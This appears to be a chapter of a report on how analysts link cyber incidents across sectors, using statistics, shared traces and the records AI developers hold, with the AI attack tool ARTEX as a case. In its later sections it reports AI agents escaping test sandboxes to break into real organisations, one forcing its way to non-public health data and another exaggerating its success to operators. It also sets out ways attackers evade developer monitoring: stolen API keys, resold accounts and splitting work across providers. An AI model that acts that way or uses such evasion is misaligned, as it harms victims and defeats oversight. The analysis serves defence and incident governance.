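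The data had more serious flaws than the calculations. Investigators counted incidents during de Berk's shifts and discarded others from her colleagues' shifts, according to *Data selection and confounding in the court case of Lucia de Berk* (2007). They had no formal definition of an incident and relied partly on the memories of people who knew whom they suspected. *Statistical issues in Serial Killer Nurse cases* (2021) describes how several medical experts classed incidents as suspicious explicitly because she had been there. On the children's ward, all eight incidents fell on her shifts and none on the other 887, which has a probability of about one in nine million by chance. If the investigators had overlooked six incidents on those 887 shifts, the probability would be about one in 6,300.

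A court convicted de Berk in 2003, and in 2004 an appeal court found her guilty of seven murders and three attempted murders. The appeal judges said they had not relied on statistics, but they required medical proof for only one or two of the deaths. They accepted the rest partly because so many incidents on one nurse's shifts seemed too unlikely to be a coincidence. The case had started with a child's death, and it failed when the evidence that the child had been poisoned proved unsound. A court acquitted her in 2010, after she had spent more than six years in prison.

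Even a slight bias in classifying incidents can produce a link where none exists. In an invented example from Green and colleagues, deaths on a ward double from 100 to 200 in the year after a nurse arrives, for reasons unconnected with her. If unbiased experts call a tenth of the deaths suspicious in both years, the p-value is 0.59, far from significant. If knowing about the nurse leads the experts to call 5 per cent suspicious before she arrives and 15 per cent after, the p-value falls to 0.007.

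An analyst who suspects a coordinated attack is in the same position. She will phone more organisations, ask harder questions and find more oddities that seem to fit. The best protection, which Green and colleagues also recommend for medical cases, is to have someone else classify the incidents without knowing which ones belong to the suspected cluster. It also helps to check what else changed when the incidents began. On one English neonatal ward, a rise in deaths looked like foul play until a specialist recognised that it had begun on the day the ward changed its supplier of milk formula.

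### The missing data on ordinary incidents

To run these tests across sectors, analysts would need data that existing reporting systems mostly don't collect:

| Data | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Weekly counts of each kind of incident in each sector, including minor ones and plain faults | To know how many to expect |
| The number of organisations taking part, with a regular "nothing to report" from those that had no incidents | To tell a quiet week from missing reports |
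| The time of each incident, as well as the time of the report | To find clusters of events and not of paperwork |
| The suppliers, software and contractors that organisations share | To allow for dependence |
| The eventual explanation of every cluster that somebody investigated | To estimate the base rate |

The EU's financial sector had 3,383 major incidents in 2025, about 65 a week, which is enough for a reasonable estimate of the ordinary rate of major incidents. American electricity companies filed 16 reports in four years, which is too few, since the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from just over two a year to more than six.

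Estimating a sector's outage rate accurately also takes time. The uncertainty in a count of random events is roughly its square root, so an analyst needs about 100 outages to know the rate to within 10 per cent. At one outage every 30 days, that takes more than eight years, and AI agents may well change the ordinary rate before then. Smaller incidents are more common, so she could count 100 of them sooner, but organisations have little reason to report them. If four particular sectors fail together only once in ten years, she can't measure that rate directly and would learn more from a list of the suppliers they share.

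The base rate, meaning the share of clusters with a single attacker behind them, would be the hardest to estimate. If analysts thoroughly investigated 300 clusters and found no single attacker behind any of them, the true share could still be as high as one in 100, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. With the test described above, the chance that the next alarm was real could then be anywhere from almost zero to nearly a half.

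## Linking incidents by the traces an attacker leaves

After a statistical test flags an unusual cluster of incidents, an analyst still has to determine whether one actor is behind them. She does this by comparing the traces they left, such as network addresses, pieces of code or habits. A shared trace is good evidence of a single actor only if two unrelated attackers would rarely have it in common. In the second half of 2026, many kinds of attackers started using the same AI attack tool, ARTEX, and traces that looked distinctive in August were common by November.

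### Five kinds of trace

| Trace | Example of a match | Why two actors might share it |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Two victims log the same network address | Attackers rent servers, and providers reassign addresses |
| Code | Two victims find the same malicious program | Attackers sell, steal and publish code |
| Techniques | Both intruders stole a login and then created a new account | Most attackers rely on a few common techniques |
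| Timing | Both intrusions happened at night in the same week | So did thousands of others |
| Choice of victims | Both victims make computer chips | Several actors may want the same secrets |

A shared technique is usually weak evidence that two incidents have the same attacker. The *Exploit Public-Facing Application* entry in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue covers break-ins through a flaw in a website or other internet-facing system. The groups it lists include APT41, which spies for China; Scattered Spider, a loose set of mostly young English-speaking criminals; and the ransomware group Cinnamon Tempest. If two victims pick this entry on CISA's form, an analyst learns very little about whether they share an attacker.

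Code and infrastructure are usually better evidence of a link, because fewer attackers have a given program or server. But an analyst who has to decide whether to call the victims, issue a warning or drop the matter needs a more precise estimate of how strong the evidence is.

### How much a match is worth

The likelihood ratio, which measured the strength of an alarm in the statistical tests, also measures the strength of a match:

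likelihood ratio = chance of a match if one actor caused both incidents ÷ chance of a match if two actors did

Suppose that before looking at the traces, an analyst puts the odds that one actor caused two intrusions at 1 to 1,000. She then finds the same hacking tool in both, one that appears in only one intrusion out of 500. If an actor who has this tool always uses it, and one actor caused both intrusions, the tool is certain to be in the second whenever it is in the first. If a different actor caused the second, the chance of finding the tool there is 1 in 500. The match is therefore 500 times as likely with one actor as with two, which raises the odds to 500 to 1,000, or 1 to 2.

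| Share of intrusions in which the tool appears | Likelihood ratio | Odds after the match | Chance of a single actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 500 | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 1 to 10 | 9% |
| 1 in 10 | 10 | 1 to 100 | 1% |

She has found the same trace in every row, but in the first row it justifies calling both victims, and in the last it barely matters. To tell which row applies, she needs to know how common the tool currently is.

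An analyst can combine several matches by multiplying their likelihood ratios, but only if the traces are independent. Suppose both victims log the same tool name, the same style of task label and the same bursts of rapid requests, each with a ratio of 10. If the tool produces all three traces, they count as one match with a ratio of 10, and multiplying them to get 1,000 would overstate the evidence.

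A combination of tools can be more distinctive than any one of them, depending on how often they are used together. If one intrusion in 10 involves one tool and one in 20 involves another, both should appear by chance in one intrusion in 200. But if half the intrusions that involve the first tool also involve the second, both appear in one in 20.

### Matching people's records

Statisticians use the same ratio to decide whether two records describe the same person, for example when they look for a hospital's former patients in a register of deaths. Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter set out the standard theory of record linkage in 1969:

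1. For each field, such as surname or month of birth, estimate how often two records agree if they belong to the same person, and how often if they don't.
2. Divide the first figure by the second for each field that agrees. For a field that disagrees, do the same with the chances of disagreement.
3. Multiply the results for all the fields.
4. Accept the pair if the total is above an upper threshold and reject it if it is below a lower one. Give the pairs in between to a clerk.

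Suppose the month of birth agrees in 97 per cent of pairs of records that belong to the same person, with typing errors explaining the rest, and in one in 12 of the other pairs. Agreement then multiplies the odds that two records belong to the same person by about 12, and disagreement divides them by about 30. A shared surname multiplies the odds by nearly 10,000 if one person in 10,000 has it, but by only about 100 if one in 100 does. Similarly, a shared hacking tool is stronger evidence that two incidents have the same attacker when few attackers use it, but a rare tool can become popular within a few months.

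The clerk in the fourth step would also be useful for incident reports, since many pairs will be too doubtful to announce but worth keeping. The first step is harder to copy. Statisticians can measure how often dates of birth agree because people keep the same one for life, but attackers change their tools, and some try to avoid a match.

### Linking crimes by behaviour

Researchers have also tested whether police can link crimes by the offender's behaviour when they have no DNA or fingerprints. In 2019 the psychologist Jessica Woodhams and colleagues compared every pair among 3,364 sexual offences from five countries and measured how much the offenders' behaviour overlapped. A random pair by the same offender looked more alike than a random pair by different offenders 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

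The score fell to 0.79 for unsolved series that police knew about only from DNA. This lower figure is probably the better guide to real work, because analysts mostly deal with unsolved crimes, and police may have solved the other series partly because the crimes looked alike.

Even with an AUC of 0.86, most flagged pairs can be unrelated when true links are rare. If the similarity scores follow two bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flags 1 per cent of unrelated pairs finds only about 21 per cent of the related ones. This gives a likelihood ratio of 21, so a flag raises the odds that a pair is related from 1:1,000 to about 1:50. For the unsolved series, the ratio would be about 12. Detectives can use behaviour to decide which pairs to look at first, but they need other evidence to establish a link.

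An attack across sectors is more like a series of different crimes, such as a burglary, a fraud and an assault. Matthew Tonkin and colleagues studied such series in 2011, using only the distance and the number of days between two crimes. These two measures distinguished pairs of crimes by the same offender from pairs by different offenders about as well when the crimes were of different types as when they were of the same type. The result is encouraging, but it depends on offenders staying near home. An online attacker can reach a water utility and an airline a thousand miles apart on the same afternoon, and the number of days between two incidents is little help in linking them when so many happen every day.

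### ARTEX, a tool with many users

In July 2026, a developer using the name Autumn-27 published ARTEX, a tool for testing systems with their owners' permission, on the code-sharing site GitHub. *ARTEX and beyond* (2026), by the security research team Cisco Talos, describes how it works. An operator gives ARTEX a target and an objective, and an AI agent breaks the objective into tasks. Other agents carry out the tasks with security tools and record what they find in a shared map. The operator must connect an AI model, most often a cheap Chinese one, because ARTEX doesn't include its own.

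Criminals and spies were using ARTEX by August. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), the first of two public notices, came out on 13 November and lists victims in finance, government, technology, defence, semiconductors, energy, healthcare, manufacturing, telecommunications and law. In some intrusions, attackers gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target. In South Korea, attackers copied about 67,000 people's personal details from financial institutions.

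Other attackers compromised the cloud backup service of ConnectWise, which sells software for managing companies' computers, and used it to target more than 2,250 downstream accounts. The FBI's notice first said the attack "enabled access" to those accounts. The version reprinted six days later in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026) said the attack "resulted in attempted sign-ins", which could mean far fewer victims.

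The developer withdrew ARTEX from GitHub on 8 October, but copies, modified versions and a paid edition stayed in circulation. *ARTEX* (Lake, 2026) reports that Censys, a company that scans the internet, soon found 1,465 computers with exposed copies. The FBI's notice put the number at more than 1,600. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) relays a count of 8,427 control consoles seen between June and late November, 7,596 of them first seen after the withdrawal. Researchers and legitimate testers run some of these consoles, and the count doesn't show who runs the others.

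More than one group uses ARTEX. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six: Storm-0940, Storm-3358, Onyx Sleet, Pearl Sleet, Crystal Typhoon and Salt Typhoon. Microsoft uses "Typhoon" for groups it connects to China and "Sleet" for those it connects to North Korea. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) also reports that Amazon found "disparate Chinese-nexus threat groups" among the users. They stole access to AI services and used it for further thefts.

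On 5 December the FBI widened its warning to AI attack tools in general. The signs it lists include speed, the word "artex", the use of newly discovered logins, bursts of traffic and numbered series of names. *ARTEX Intrusions*, by the security company Huntress, reports more than 270 commands in an hour.

These signs help a victim recognise an AI agent but do little to link incidents, because they identify the tool and not its user. Constantin (2026), in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*, notes that the FBI named no victims, so outsiders can't check which of the incidents are linked.

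### False links from a common tool

*Agentic Attacks in the Wild* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026), written for the cloud security company Wiz, warns against treating ARTEX activity as a single campaign. The mistake is easy to make because any two intrusion reports with signs of ARTEX look like a possible link. If a tenth of 1,000 reports show these signs, those 100 reports form 4,950 such pairs.

Rapid adoption makes this worse. Only 831 of the 8,427 consoles had appeared before ARTEX left GitHub, so the total grew about tenfold in under seven weeks. If the tool's share of intrusions grew as fast, an analyst still using the old likelihood ratio in late November would have overrated every match by a factor of ten. Nobody publishes an up-to-date figure for that share.

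Similar incidents can be the work of different actors. *The Agentic AI threat cluster*, from the security company Tenable, tracks seven incidents involving AI agents and attributes them to three actors. In one incident, in July 2026, agents mapped 21 connected government systems in Taiwan and compromised 85 accounts in about four days. If each incident belongs to one of the three actors, treating the cluster as a single campaign would wrongly link between 11 and 16 of the 21 possible pairs of incidents.

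Network addresses have a similar weakness. The FBI's December notice lists 102 addresses but warns that providers may since have reassigned some to harmless users, and advises defenders to look for other evidence before relying on one. In the earlier Danish firewall attacks, addresses that analysts associated with Russian military intelligence turned out to have served a criminal botnet as well.

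### Missed links from varied attacks

AI agents also make one actor's attacks look less alike. The FBI's November notice lists 15 ways ARTEX users gained initial access, from stolen passwords to flaws in web applications. A human team tends to repeat the few methods it knows well, but an agent can try many and use whichever works, so the method reflects the victim's weaknesses more than the attacker's habits.

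Suppose, for simplicity, that agents use each of the 15 methods equally often. Two victims of the same actor will then share a method one time in 15, and so will two victims of different actors. The likelihood ratio for a match is therefore 1, so a match is no evidence that the same actor attacked both victims.

A mismatch is also weaker evidence against a single actor when AI agents write new code for nearly every victim, and an analyst may not notice this. Suppose any two victims of a human team have an 80 per cent chance of finding the same malicious program, and unrelated incidents almost never share one. If two victims have different programs, the likelihood ratio is 0.2 divided by nearly 1, so the analyst can cut the odds of a single actor to a fifth. Now suppose that with AI agents the chance of a shared program is only 5 per cent. The ratio for a mismatch is then about 0.95, and she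 should barely lower the odds. If she still cuts them to a fifth, she will dismiss real links.

Sharing IP addresses also helps less. McCarthy and Ramati report that in one campaign nearly every request came from a different address, with more than 220 addresses used against a single target. That is more than twice as many as the FBI listed for all the activity in its December notice.

### How investigators linked ARTEX victims anyway

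Wiz calls that campaign ARTEX-Harvester, and McCarthy and Ramati tie it, with varying confidence, to more than a dozen organisations between late October and mid-November. They relied on several signals, including an unusual build of a common software library, overlapping pools of addresses, and task numbers that rose from one victim to the next. The task numbers seem the most valuable, because other attackers might use the same library build or rent addresses from the same supplier, but unrelated operators would each keep their own count.

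Somebody had to see the technical records of several victims to notice the task numbers. Wiz had access to such records because it protects many companies' cloud systems. A regulator who received only a short written report from each victim probably could not have noticed the numbers.

The ARTEX campaign most like the invented case came to light in another way, when the security company CrowdStrike watched a single ARTEX controller, the server from which an operator directs the agents, attack organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days in October. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) summarises CrowdStrike's findings. The operation targeted more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries and telecommunications companies. One part of it targeted 19 American organisations in the pharmaceutical, semiconductor, defence,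 nuclear and financial sectors. *ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026) describes a human operator directing a hierarchy of agents that shared information and changed course when blocked.

The 19 organisations would have had trouble discovering that they shared an attacker. CrowdStrike could link them because the controller sometimes left its target files and the agents' transcripts exposed, so the list of victims came from the attacker's own files. These files are much stronger evidence of a link than any resemblance between the intrusions. CrowdStrike separately attributes the attacks to a Chinese group it calls Vapor Panda, but it cites no confirmation of that judgement from a government or a victim.

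The DFIR Report's *Bissa scanner exposed* (2026) describes a similar find from April, a server with more than 13,000 files from an AI-assisted operation against many victims. Such discoveries are valuable, but defenders can't rely on them, because the attacker has to be careless and someone has to find the server in time. AI developers can also see the attacker's side, through the requests sent to their models.

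### Olympic Destroyer: planted evidence

An attacker can also plant false traces. On 9 February 2018, during the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, malware disrupted the Games' wireless network, website and ticketing. Researchers named it Olympic Destroyer and compared its code with older programs. Some found that it resembled the work of Lazarus, a North Korean group known for bank thefts. Others saw fragments from Chinese groups' tools, or similarities to NotPetya, a destructive Russian program from 2017.

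The strongest match was with Lazarus. Programs often contain a hidden record of the software that built them, and the record in this program was identical to one in a Lazarus program. In March, the security company Kaspersky showed that the record was forged. It described older programming tools than those used to build the rest of the file. Somebody had apparently copied it so that investigators would blame North Korea.

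Michael Matonis, an analyst at the security company FireEye, ignored the code and looked at the malicious documents that had come before the attack. They resembled documents sent to targets in Ukraine. He followed the web addresses behind them to a domain that the FBI had connected with attempts to break into American state election boards in 2016. This infrastructure, which the attackers had not thought to disguise, linked the attack on a sporting event to the attempts on election offices. In October 2020, US prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over the Olympic attack and others.

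If attackers can plant a trace, a match can be much weaker evidence that two incidents share an actor. Suppose a hidden record matches by coincidence in one of every 100,000 pairs of unrelated programs. Without forgery, the likelihood ratio is up to 100,000. If attackers forge such a match in one case out of 200, two different actors will produce one about once in 200 cases, and the ratio falls to about 200. For any trace that somebody could copy, the chance of forgery can matter far more than the chance of coincidence and is much harder to estimate.

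AI agents could make forged traces more common, since they can study published reports about other groups and imitate them with little effort. The name "artex" in a log is even easier to forge, because anyone can type it. An analyst can partly guard against forgery by considering how hard each trace would be to fake and giving more weight to traces that an attacker would not expect her to see.

### Matching reports by meaning

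When victims have no technical traces to share, an analyst has only their written accounts. Language models can compare these accounts by meaning, so "tricked our clerk" and "credential phishing" count as similar even though they share no words.

Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025), in *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, tested this on the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI. Several reports often describe the same incident, and editors match them by hand. The data contained 3,805 reports about 815 incidents. The method had three steps:

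1. A small language model turned the text of each report and each incident into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings got similar lists.
2. A program compared the new report's list with every incident's list and gave each pair a similarity score.
3. It ranked the incidents by score and showed the best matches to an editor.

| Method | Right incident among the first three |
|---|---|
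| Matching words | 58.4% |
| Language model, titles only | 77.2% |
| Language model, titles and descriptions | 98.2% |

With this result, the editors could check three candidates instead of 815. Long descriptions worked almost as well as short ones. In another test, accuracy rose from 92.1 per cent with 571 training reports to 95.3 per cent with 2,855, though it dipped in between.

This task was much easier than linking attacks, though, because reports about the same incident usually mention the same company, place and kind of harm. In the example Russo and colleagues give, one headline gives the number of workers who needed treatment and the other the number who went to hospital, but both articles describe a machine puncturing a can of bear repellent in an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey. Every test report also had a correct match in the database, so the test doesn't show how often the method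 would attach a report to an unrelated incident, which is the more important figure for an analyst who wants to avoid false links.

The invented case shows why similar meaning is the wrong thing to look for when the harms differ. The usual similarity score for two lists of numbers, a and b, is the cosine:

similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (length of a × length of b)

The length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Real lists have hundreds of numbers with no simple meaning, but suppose each list has only three, measuring how much a report is about medicines, aircraft and wrong records. The pharmacist's report scores (4, 0, 3) and the airline's scores (0, 4, 3), so their similarity is 9 / (5 × 5), or 0.36. A report from another pharmacy, where somebody really did miscount the boxes, scores (3, 0, 4). Its similarity to the first pharmacist's report is 24 / (5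 × 5), or 0.96.

The software would therefore rank the innocent miscount far above the airline incident, although the same actor attacked the airline and the first pharmacy. The two pharmacy reports do mean nearly the same thing, so a model that compared the texts more accurately would make the same mistake. Russo and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss causes that a report doesn't describe, and suggest that larger language models might find deeper connections. A larger model could infer that a wrong stock figure and a wrong maintenance record might both come from a stolen login, but that explanation would be equally plausible for thousands of other pairs.

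A language model might be more useful for collecting details that the reports leave out. It could process each report as it arrives and prompt the victim for the account that changed the record, the time of the change, and the supplier that the account belonged to. Suppose the answers show that the same contractor's login was active at the water utility and the airline. If an actor who steals such a login uses it at both in one case out of five, and only one unrelated pair of intrusions in 10,000 shares a stolen login, the likelihood ratio is 2,000. Odds of 1 to 1,000 in favour of a single actor would then become 2 to 1.

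## What AI developers can see of an attack

If the actor in the invented case runs all eight attacks through one account with an AI company, the company can see all the victims in that account's records, without having to compare a pharmacist's report with an airline's. In 2025 and 2026, AI developers used such records to link victims in unrelated sectors, sometimes within days of starting to look. They were often slow to tell the victims, and no law yet clearly requires them to report an attack like the invented one.

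### One account, many victims

An AI agent works in a loop. Its software sends the model a goal and the results so far, the model replies with the next command, and the software runs it against the victim and sends back the output. Unless attackers run the model on computers they control, every turn of the loop passes through the servers of the developer or a cloud company. The developer may therefore receive the attacker's instructions, the victims' network addresses and even stolen files, all under one account, while a victim such as a water utility sees only the commands that reach its own network.

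CISA's analysts start with separate incidents and look for one actor behind them, whereas an AI developer starts with one customer and has to decide whether that customer is an attacker. This decision is hard because many companies pay specialists to break into their systems and report the weaknesses, and those specialists ask an AI model for much the same help as attackers do.

### Two campaigns disclosed in 2025

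Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, a programming agent built on the company's Claude models, to steal data and demand ransoms. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The victims would have known they had been attacked, because ransom notes appeared on their screens. But Claude tailored each note to the victim's finances and gave a separate contact address, and the demands ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000, so two victims who compared their notes might not have realised that they came from the same source.

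The connection was much easier to see from Anthropic's side. Every request came with a file in which the operator had saved a list of methods and a cover story about authorised security testing. Anthropic does not say how it first noticed the operation, which it dates to June 2025. It banned the accounts and gave technical indicators to "key partners", but its report, published in August, does not mention telling the victims.

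Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that used Claude Code to target about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsors the group. The operators claimed to work for security firms and broke the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate. Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, performing several operations a second at its busiest. The sustained activity eventually led Anthropic to detect the group in mid-September. Over the next ten days, Anthropic traced the campaign, banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and worked with the authorities. The public learned of the campaign in November.

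The hypothetical attack lasts ten days. If a developer noticed it on day four and took ten days to investigate, it would have the full picture on day 14, after the attack had ended. But it could ban accounts during the investigation and phone the airline before it had the full picture.

The victims would have had trouble finding the link because the group relied mostly on common open-source tools, whose traces many other attackers also leave. Anthropic's records were less reliable on whether the attacks succeeded, because Claude often exaggerated its success to its operators and sometimes claimed to have logins that did not work. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions among the about 30 targets. A developer's records are therefore very good evidence that one actor targeted certain organisations, but weaker evidence of what happened at each. The victims' logs are better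 for that, so an investigator would want both.

### More campaigns in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, including several campaigns that had many victims.

| Likely actor | Targets |
|---|---|
| Russian state espionage group | More than 20 organisations, mainly government, diplomatic and defence bodies |
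| Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates | About 50 organisations in education, retail, energy, technology, healthcare, finance, manufacturing and government |
| One French-speaking political activist | 42 parties, media outlets, think tanks and their suppliers, of which the activist got into at least 14 |
| Russian-speaking criminal | About 30 AI companies in four days |
| Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective | An airline, an energy company, a retail chain and software suppliers with thousands of customers |

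The ShinyHunters victims look most like those in the invented case, but they are the most loosely linked to each other. Anthropic describes several operators with their own tools and ways of working, and concludes from their approaches and objectives that they belonged to one operation. That is weak evidence, and the meaning of "one actor" is unclear for a collective whose members come and go.

A lone activist, a criminal crew and a state service all ran campaigns that would have needed a skilled team a year earlier.

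These cases are a small selection. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse, about 16 a week, after finding them through automatic checks and its investigators' work. A ban stops the account but doesn't reveal which organisations the customer had attacked.

Google can sometimes see both an attacker's use of AI and the effects on the victim. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on evidence from the use of Google's Gemini models and from the work of Mandiant, Google's incident response business, at breached organisations. Analysts with access to both could match an attacker's requests to a victim's logs without waiting for anyone to file a report. Google also believes it may have prevented a wide-scale attack in 2026 by discovering the attacker's exploit first. AI had probably helped to develop the exploit, which targeted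 a previously unknown software flaw.

### When the intruder is the developer's own model

In several cases in 2026, the intruder was a model that its developer was testing or using internally. The developer had the agent's records from the start and should have been the first to know about the intrusion, but it usually found out late, and in one case the victim found out first.

In July, OpenAI's models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributes the attack to an autonomous AI agent system. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, the company had already reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible.

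For the next four days, each company had only part of the evidence. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* sets out the sequence. On 16 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI. On 19 July OpenAI linked suspicious activity on its own systems to a cybersecurity test of its models. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen logins it had found in its investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same event. According to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, people familiar with the investigation told reporters that OpenAI had not noticed its agent's hacking until well after Hugging Face had contained it.

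The two companies missed the link until one of them mentioned a specific login, even though they were already in contact, had expert staff, and knew that something serious had happened. A water utility and an airline would have none of those advantages.

OpenAI's announcement on 21 July prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which began on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs. By the next day, staff had found three cases in which Claude had broken into real organisations, the earliest in April. The instructions had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In one case, Claude published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems within about an hour.

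Anthropic tried to contact the three organisations on 27 July. It reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything. The evidence had been in Anthropic's files for up to three months, and staff took about a day to find it once they looked.

These three intrusions also show why a link between incidents does not prove that someone coordinated them. The same company was behind all three, but nobody had coordinated them. Three different models carried them out in separate tests, using different methods and with no shared purpose. Meta and Google later disclosed intrusions by their own models during tests.

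An Australian agency waited longer to hear from OpenAI. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents that a minister released to parliament:

- 19 June: an internal OpenAI agent, researching medical spending, fails to get non-public data from one government body. It then breaks into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieves public and non-public data.
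- 12 August: OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date, after a review of billions of agent runs.
- 10 September: OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public.
- 11 September: staff find the email during a daily check of the inbox, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- 15 September: the agency confirms that the portal has a security flaw.

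OpenAI sent the email 83 days after the intrusion and 29 days after recording the incident. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator learned of the breach nine days later. The email was easy to mistake for a routine bug report because it described the matter as a "security vulnerability" that an OpenAI model had identified.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the delay and the manner of the notification unacceptable. In ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), he dates the breach to 18 July, a month later than the released documents do. An inquiry will examine why Australia's own security agencies missed it. Hollingworth (2026) reports in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that the government says the intruder exposed no personal information, but that three other government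 systems may have been compromised.

In another case, OpenAI did not confirm that a group of its agents had targeted a German wiki until after Reuters had reported it, according to Fortune (2026). Unnamed employees said that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone and argued that the industry had no standard for disclosing such incidents.

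### How an attacker can stay out of view

A developer can't see how people use its open-weight models on their own computers. If someone rents such a model from a hosting company, that company may have usage records but may not have a team that looks for attacks.

Attackers who use a commercial model can hide their activity by using someone else's account. The French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys, the secret codes that let a program use a paid service. The activist's software switched between keys, which mixed its requests with those of the keys' owners. A ShinyHunters affiliate used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack further organisations. SecurityBrief US, citing Google's research, describes an intruder who switched on AI services inside a victim's cloud account, where the activity would look like the victim's.

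Resold access can also cause false links. Suppose a reseller passes 500 customers' requests through one account, and eight of those customers, acting independently, each attack a different organisation. The developer sees a single account attack a utility, an airline, five banks and a pharmacy. An investigator who assumed that one account meant one actor would wrongly conclude that the attacks were coordinated.

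Dividing the work among several AI companies is even simpler. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) describes Chinese-language accounts that used ChatGPT to research phishing automation they wanted to run on DeepSeek, a Chinese model. If the actor in the invented case split its eight victims evenly among four companies' models, each company would see one pair of victims. Together, the companies would see four of the 28 possible pairs, and none would know the size of the attack.

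Privacy limits how far developers should go in closing these gaps. To find one attacker, they have to monitor the requests of many innocent customers, including lawyers and doctors with confidential work. Removing names helps, but *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) points out that privacy concerns remain even with coded or combined data. Deleting records quickly protects customers better, but the developer may then have nothing to search when an airline reports an attack two months later. In July, Anthropic could find intrusions that had happened in April because it had kept its test transcripts.

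### What developers pass on

Developers exchange some information about attackers. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed in 2025 to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. Anthropic used private sharing partnerships to find more accounts belonging to North Koreans who had obtained remote jobs by fraud. According to Axios, OpenAI confirmed in October 2025 that an actor it had stopped was the same one Anthropic had recently described in public, so each company had seen part of that actor's activity.

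Published reports help others search for the same attacker. Anthropic's September 2026 report includes network addresses and web domains for several campaigns, but it came out up to nine months after the activity it covers. An attacker could have replaced all of those addresses and domains by then.

Developers largely decide for themselves what to tell governments and victims. Anthropic shares intelligence with authorities "where appropriate", and in the ShinyHunters case it also worked with victims. A victim that is notified can repair its own systems but may not learn who else was attacked. The most useful step for linking incidents would be for developers to send the full list of victims to one body that deals with every sector, such as CISA. The planned AI sharing centres could also serve this purpose if developers agreed to send them victims' names as well as technical indicators.

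OpenAI has promised more consistency about its own models. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*, the company said in September 2026 that it was working with dozens of regulators. It then announced a framework for tracking and disclosing cases in which its models act without permission. That framework would not necessarily cover a customer who directs a model to steal from banks, because the model would be following instructions.

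Investigators would also need the underlying records. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep certain information about an agent's activity and give it to investigators on request. The agent's written reasoning can help explain why it acted, and its tool use can show what it did to a system. In the Hugging Face case, investigators might have used such records to identify the intruder within hours if somebody had known which developer to ask.

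### Would the law require a report?

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. As Sidhu and colleagues explain, the term covers four situations:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and this leads to death or injury;
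- a catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely.

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same definition of a critical safety incident but sets a 72-hour deadline.

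Article 73 of the EU's AI Act applies to high-risk AI systems, such as those that help run critical infrastructure or select job applicants. Providers must report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a death within ten, and other serious incidents within 15. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the requirements for high-risk systems. A general programming agent is not normally a high-risk system. Article 55, which has applied since August 2025, separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but this duty also depends on serious harm.

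| Version of the invented attack | SB 53, and the RAISE Act once it applies | Article 73, if the AI system is high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| A person directs the agents, and nobody is hurt | No report | Probably no report, unless access to patients' records breached fundamental rights |
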